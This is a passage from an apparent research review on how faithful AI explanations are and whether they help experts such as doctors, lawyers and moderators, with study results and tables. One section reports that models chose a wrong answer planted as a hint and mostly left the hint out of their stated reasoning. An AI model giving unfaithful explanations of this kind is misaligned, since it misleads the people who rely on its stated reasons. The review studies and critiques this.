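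*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 multiple-choice questions of the kind used in US medical licensing exams. Three commercial models from 2025 answered each question and listed their reasoning steps, and they were right between 86 and 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then blacked out the part of the question that corresponded to one step and asked again. This changed the answer for only about 10 per cent of the steps. By itself, that is weak evidence that the steps were unfaithful, because a question may contain three signs of the same illness and any two may be enough to identify it.

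In a second, more revealing test, the team added to each question a hint that named a wrong answer as the correct one. The models chose that answer in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it about half the time. A doctor reading an explanation that omitted the hint would have seen a medical argument for an answer the model had probably chosen because of the hint.

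*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, on 150 similar questions, explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones, possibly because easy questions contain more evidence than the model needs, so changing a single piece rarely affects the answer. A doctor can't assume that a model used the reasons it gave just because its answer was right.

### Words that the model picks out

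A model can explain its label by copying out the words that support it instead of writing a paragraph. Researchers can compare these words more easily with the ones a person marked, and can delete them to see whether they affected the label.

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on sentences from film reviews in three languages, news articles that might contain signs of forced labour, and claims about the climate with evidence from Wikipedia. For the reviews and articles, they first asked the models for a label, then asked for the supporting words only if the label was correct.

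On the film reviews, agreement with people's marks was mostly moderate, with kappas of 0.4 to 0.6, though it fell to just over 0.3 for some models in Danish and Italian. Across the tasks, agreement depended heavily on the length of the text and the difficulty of the question. The climate claims were hard for people too, with an average kappa of only 0.36 between pairs of human annotators. One claim was that the polar bear population had been growing, with no place or period given.

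Brandl and Eberle conclude that the words the models picked were faithful, meaning they mattered to the prediction. Attribution methods tended to emphasise tokens related to the input's structure and formatting instead. This result is more encouraging than Afolabi and colleagues', but the tasks were different. The reviews and articles also included only correct predictions, so we can't tell from them whether the chosen words would help an expert notice a mistake.

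In *UkrMeme*, Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova (2026) compared the two kinds of explanation on memes about the war in Ukraine. Two models that process both images and text labelled the persuasion techniques in each meme and listed the most relevant words. The team also scored the words with layer-wise relevance propagation, the attribution method the Scandinavian health company used for debugging. The table covers 200 memes originally written in Ukrainian and sorts the words that only one of the two methods selected.

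| Type of word | Only in the model's own list | Only among the top attribution scores |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 32% | 13% |
| Persuasive, such as slogans | 18% | 16% |
| Neutral content, such as events and dates | 31% | 33% |
| Names | 13% | 17% |
| Other | 6% | 21% |

The model's list contained far more emotional words than the list based on attribution scores. Neutral content was the largest group in the attribution list, but "other" was also much more common there than in the model's list. Andrushko and colleagues explain the difference in "other" by pointing to function words and punctuation. But they had already removed punctuation and common function words before the comparison, so numbers and unclear fragments may account for much of it.

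A reader looking for persuasion would probably find the emotional words more convincing, but this doesn't show which list is closer to what the model used. Relevance propagation depends on the developer's choice of rules, and GPT-4o, which sorted the words into types, was right on only 80 per cent of a small test sample. The two methods also often agreed when the predicted labels were very inaccurate, which suggests that the models used relevant words but linked them to the wrong technique. Agreement between two explanations is therefore not evidence that the label is correct.

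### How doctors and lawyers rate written reasons

Legal experts have rated some written explanations very highly. For *PROSLEX* (2026), experts in Indian law rated how well a model's explanation matched the statute it had predicted, on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-4 averaged 3.91 and DeepSeek 3.83. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) also describes its explanations as good overall, but its own authors rated them, and only when the prediction was correct.

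The usual criteria for judging explanations measure the quality of the legal argument. *Vichara* (2026) asked three practising advocates to rate explanations of predicted appeal outcomes for clarity, linking and usefulness. *NyayaRAG* (2025) used factual accuracy, legal relevance and completeness. A lawyer is well qualified to judge all of these, but an explanation can meet them even if the model never used the argument it gives. A model that relied on the name of the court could still get full marks.

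Asking experts to rate faithfulness directly doesn't solve this problem. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists with at least ten years' experience compared pairs of written explanations for 50 patient episodes. The model being explained used measurements over time rather than text. The specialists could see the analysis of the model that each explanation was based on. On faithfulness, one specialist rated 45 of the 50 pairs as ties, while another never chose a tie. Their medical experience evidently did not give them a common standard for judging what a model had used.

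A written reason is easier to check when it is split into parts that different people or programs can verify. *EviGen* (2026) produces five factors for each prediction from a patient's records. Each factor has a document reference, a quotation from that document and a short piece of reasoning. A text search can confirm that the quotation exists. Another language model checks whether the reasoning follows from the quotation, and a rationale passes only if it meets all 22 criteria. These checks matter because the records average about 100,000 tokens, too much for a clinician to reread. A real quotation with sound reasoning could still have had no effect on the prediction, so developers would also have to delete the quoted passages and rerun the model.

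### Training on better evidence

If a classifier relies on "ward", a better explanation will only make this clearer. The developer can also change the classifier, as the researchers behind FIND did when they switched off features that crowd workers considered irrelevant. CREX, the training method that Du and colleagues introduced, uses rationales that people have marked in the training texts. It adjusts the network to minimise

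prediction error + λ₁ × (penalty for relying on unmarked words) + λ₂ × (penalty for relying on many words)

where λ₁ and λ₂ control the strength of the penalties. The first penalty applies to texts with a rationale and the second to texts without one.

The penalty for unmarked words has two parts. The first adds up the sizes of their scores. Suppose a clinician has marked only "consolidation" in the four-word note. Deleting either "ward" lowers the probability by 0.02, and deleting "the" raises it by 0.08, so the first part is 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.12. The second part penalises the network if it stays confident when the marked words are deleted. Deleting "consolidation" lowers the probability of pneumonia only from 0.79 to 0.74, so training would push the classifier to depend more on that word.

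Du and colleagues tried this on film reviews with three types of network, testing them on reviews from the same dataset and on a separate collection of 50,000 reviews.

| Network | Same dataset, ordinary training | Same dataset, CREX | Separate collection, ordinary training | Separate collection, CREX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 93.7% | 93.8% | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| LSTM, which reads words in order | 93.2% | 94.3% | 73.6% | 75.7% |
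| Self-attention | 94.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% | 75.2% |

CREX hardly changed accuracy on the original dataset but improved it by 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points on the separate collection. Its scores also agreed better with the marked passages. The human marks account for only part of the improvement. Without any marks, the penalty for relying on many words still raised the convolutional network's accuracy on the separate collection by 1.4 points. Adding the marked passages as extra training texts also helped, and for the self-attention network it worked better than CREX. When 10 per cent of the marks were wrong, accuracy outside the original dataset fell significantly.

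Both collections contained film reviews from the same website, so the test provides little evidence about moving a classifier between hospitals. Judging a film review also takes no special training. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used rationales from specialists, who had highlighted the text that showed where a patient's cancer had started. The team trained classifiers on about 87,000 pathology reports, then added either 96,679 of these rationales or the same number of extra labelled reports.

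| Training data | Accuracy | Average F1 across cancer sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| Reports and rationales | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| Reports and extra reports | 90.8% | 0.625 |

These figures are for the better of two classifiers, but with both, rationales helped slightly and extra reports helped more. Metzner and colleagues therefore advise hospitals that want accuracy to spend their experts' time labelling more reports. Rationales made the classifiers only slightly better at identifying the passages that specialists would choose. The test reports came from the same cancer registries as the training reports, so the study can't show whether rationales would help on data from other sources, where CREX had its main advantage.

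A third approach uses no human marks. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) flag the quarter of tokens with the largest attribution scores in each text and penalise the classifier for relying on them. The method cannot distinguish spurious tokens from relevant ones, so it could flag "terrible" in a review as easily as a username.

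The team trained classifiers on three kinds of text and tested them on a fourth. Moving from reviews to tweets was the hardest case. F1 stayed above 0.91 on the kinds of text used in training but was only about 0.71 on tweets. The gap was 0.244 with the penalty, 0.260 without it, and 0.238 to 0.264 for four other methods. The differences between the best methods could easily be due to chance. Harkare and colleagues also tried to predict such gaps from how much the attribution scores changed between two kinds of text, and found no meaningful correlation. A hospital therefore can't rely on familiar-looking highlights as a sign that a classifier will work on its notes.

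### Do people decide better with explanations?

*Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviews research on how doctors, social workers and other experts use AI systems. It finds that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task, but that explanations can also make them rely too much on a system. An explanation improves decisions only if it helps people reject a system's wrong answers more often than it leads them to reject right ones.

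Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, designed an experiment to test this. They asked 480 crowd workers to estimate what share of people would find a comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers deliberately picked many comments that the classifier had misjudged, and it was right only 38 per cent of the time. These are the results for the four main groups:

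| What participants saw | Correct | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Comment and highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Comment and prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Comment, prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Adding highlights to the prediction made no difference to accuracy. People tended to follow the prediction whether it was right or wrong. They spent extra time when they saw a prediction without highlights, and adding highlights removed that extra time. Highlights without a prediction led people to underestimate toxicity more often, probably because they paid less attention to the unmarked words. When the classifier found nothing toxic, it usually highlighted nothing, and people were less inclined to question a lack of highlights than a highlighted word.

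Highlights from a simple method that always marked the same toxic words did about as well as highlights from the neural network. This fits the researchers' suggestion that people could easily find the offensive words but had trouble predicting how others would react to them. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Its participants were untrained, and the comments they judged were unusually difficult.

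Highlights have helped in a task where the classifier was better than people. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Explanations without the predicted label improved their accuracy slightly, while showing the label improved it by more than 20 per cent in relative terms. Carton and colleagues point out that when a classifier is this accurate, an explanation can improve results just by persuading people to agree with it. Nguyen's film-review study doesn't show whether highlights help people judge a prediction either, because the workers had to guess the classifier's label, not decide whether it was right.

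Written reasons can help with judgements that depend on what a text implies. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, asked 454 crowd workers to moderate 30 posts. Some workers also saw which group a post targeted and what it implied about that group. For example, asking for "one of the boys" to carry something heavy implies that women are weak. Highlighting words could not show this implication, because no word in the post states it.

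| Help | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Targeted group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Reasons written by GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Reasons written by the researchers | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

The researchers' explanations improved accuracy on both kinds of difficult post by more than seven percentage points, but each post took four or five seconds longer. However, the researchers knew the correct answers, and the form of their explanations almost revealed them, since a harmless post had "N/A" as its targeted group. Part of the improvement may come from learning the answer rather than from understanding the explanation.

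Explanations from GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, did not improve workers' judgments overall. Only 60 per cent of its explanations for the subtly toxic posts were accurate. When it described a joke about incest in Alabama as harmless, 40 per cent of workers judged the post correctly, compared with 55 per cent of those without help. Yet 77 per cent of the workers who saw its explanations agreed that these made them more aware of subtle stereotypes. Newer models would make fewer such mistakes, but people's impressions are a poor measure of whether an explanation helps them.

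### Trials with medical coders

Recent trials with professionals have mainly tested whether suggested codes help, not whether explanations do. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) gave 15 coders, nurses and physicians 20 notes each, half of them with software suggestions. The suggestions cut the typical coding time for long notes by about two minutes, or 46 per cent, but made no significant difference to the time for short ones. Accuracy rose from 62 to 67 per cent on long notes and from 60 to 70 per cent on short ones, but with so few participants both increases could be due to chance.

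*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 13-week trial in a Taiwanese hospital. Ten certified coders processed 10,688 discharge summaries, either by hand or with one of three AI systems, which the researchers rotated weekly. Two of the systems were language models, and the third was an older neural network called HAN, which highlighted the key terms behind its codes. All three saved time.

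Coders were least satisfied with HAN, despite its highlights. But HAN was also by far the least accurate model, with an F1 of 0.22 on the trial's records, compared with 0.53 and at least 0.75 for the language models. Its low ratings are therefore weak evidence against highlighting, since coders who dislike a highlight on a wrong code may be objecting to the code.
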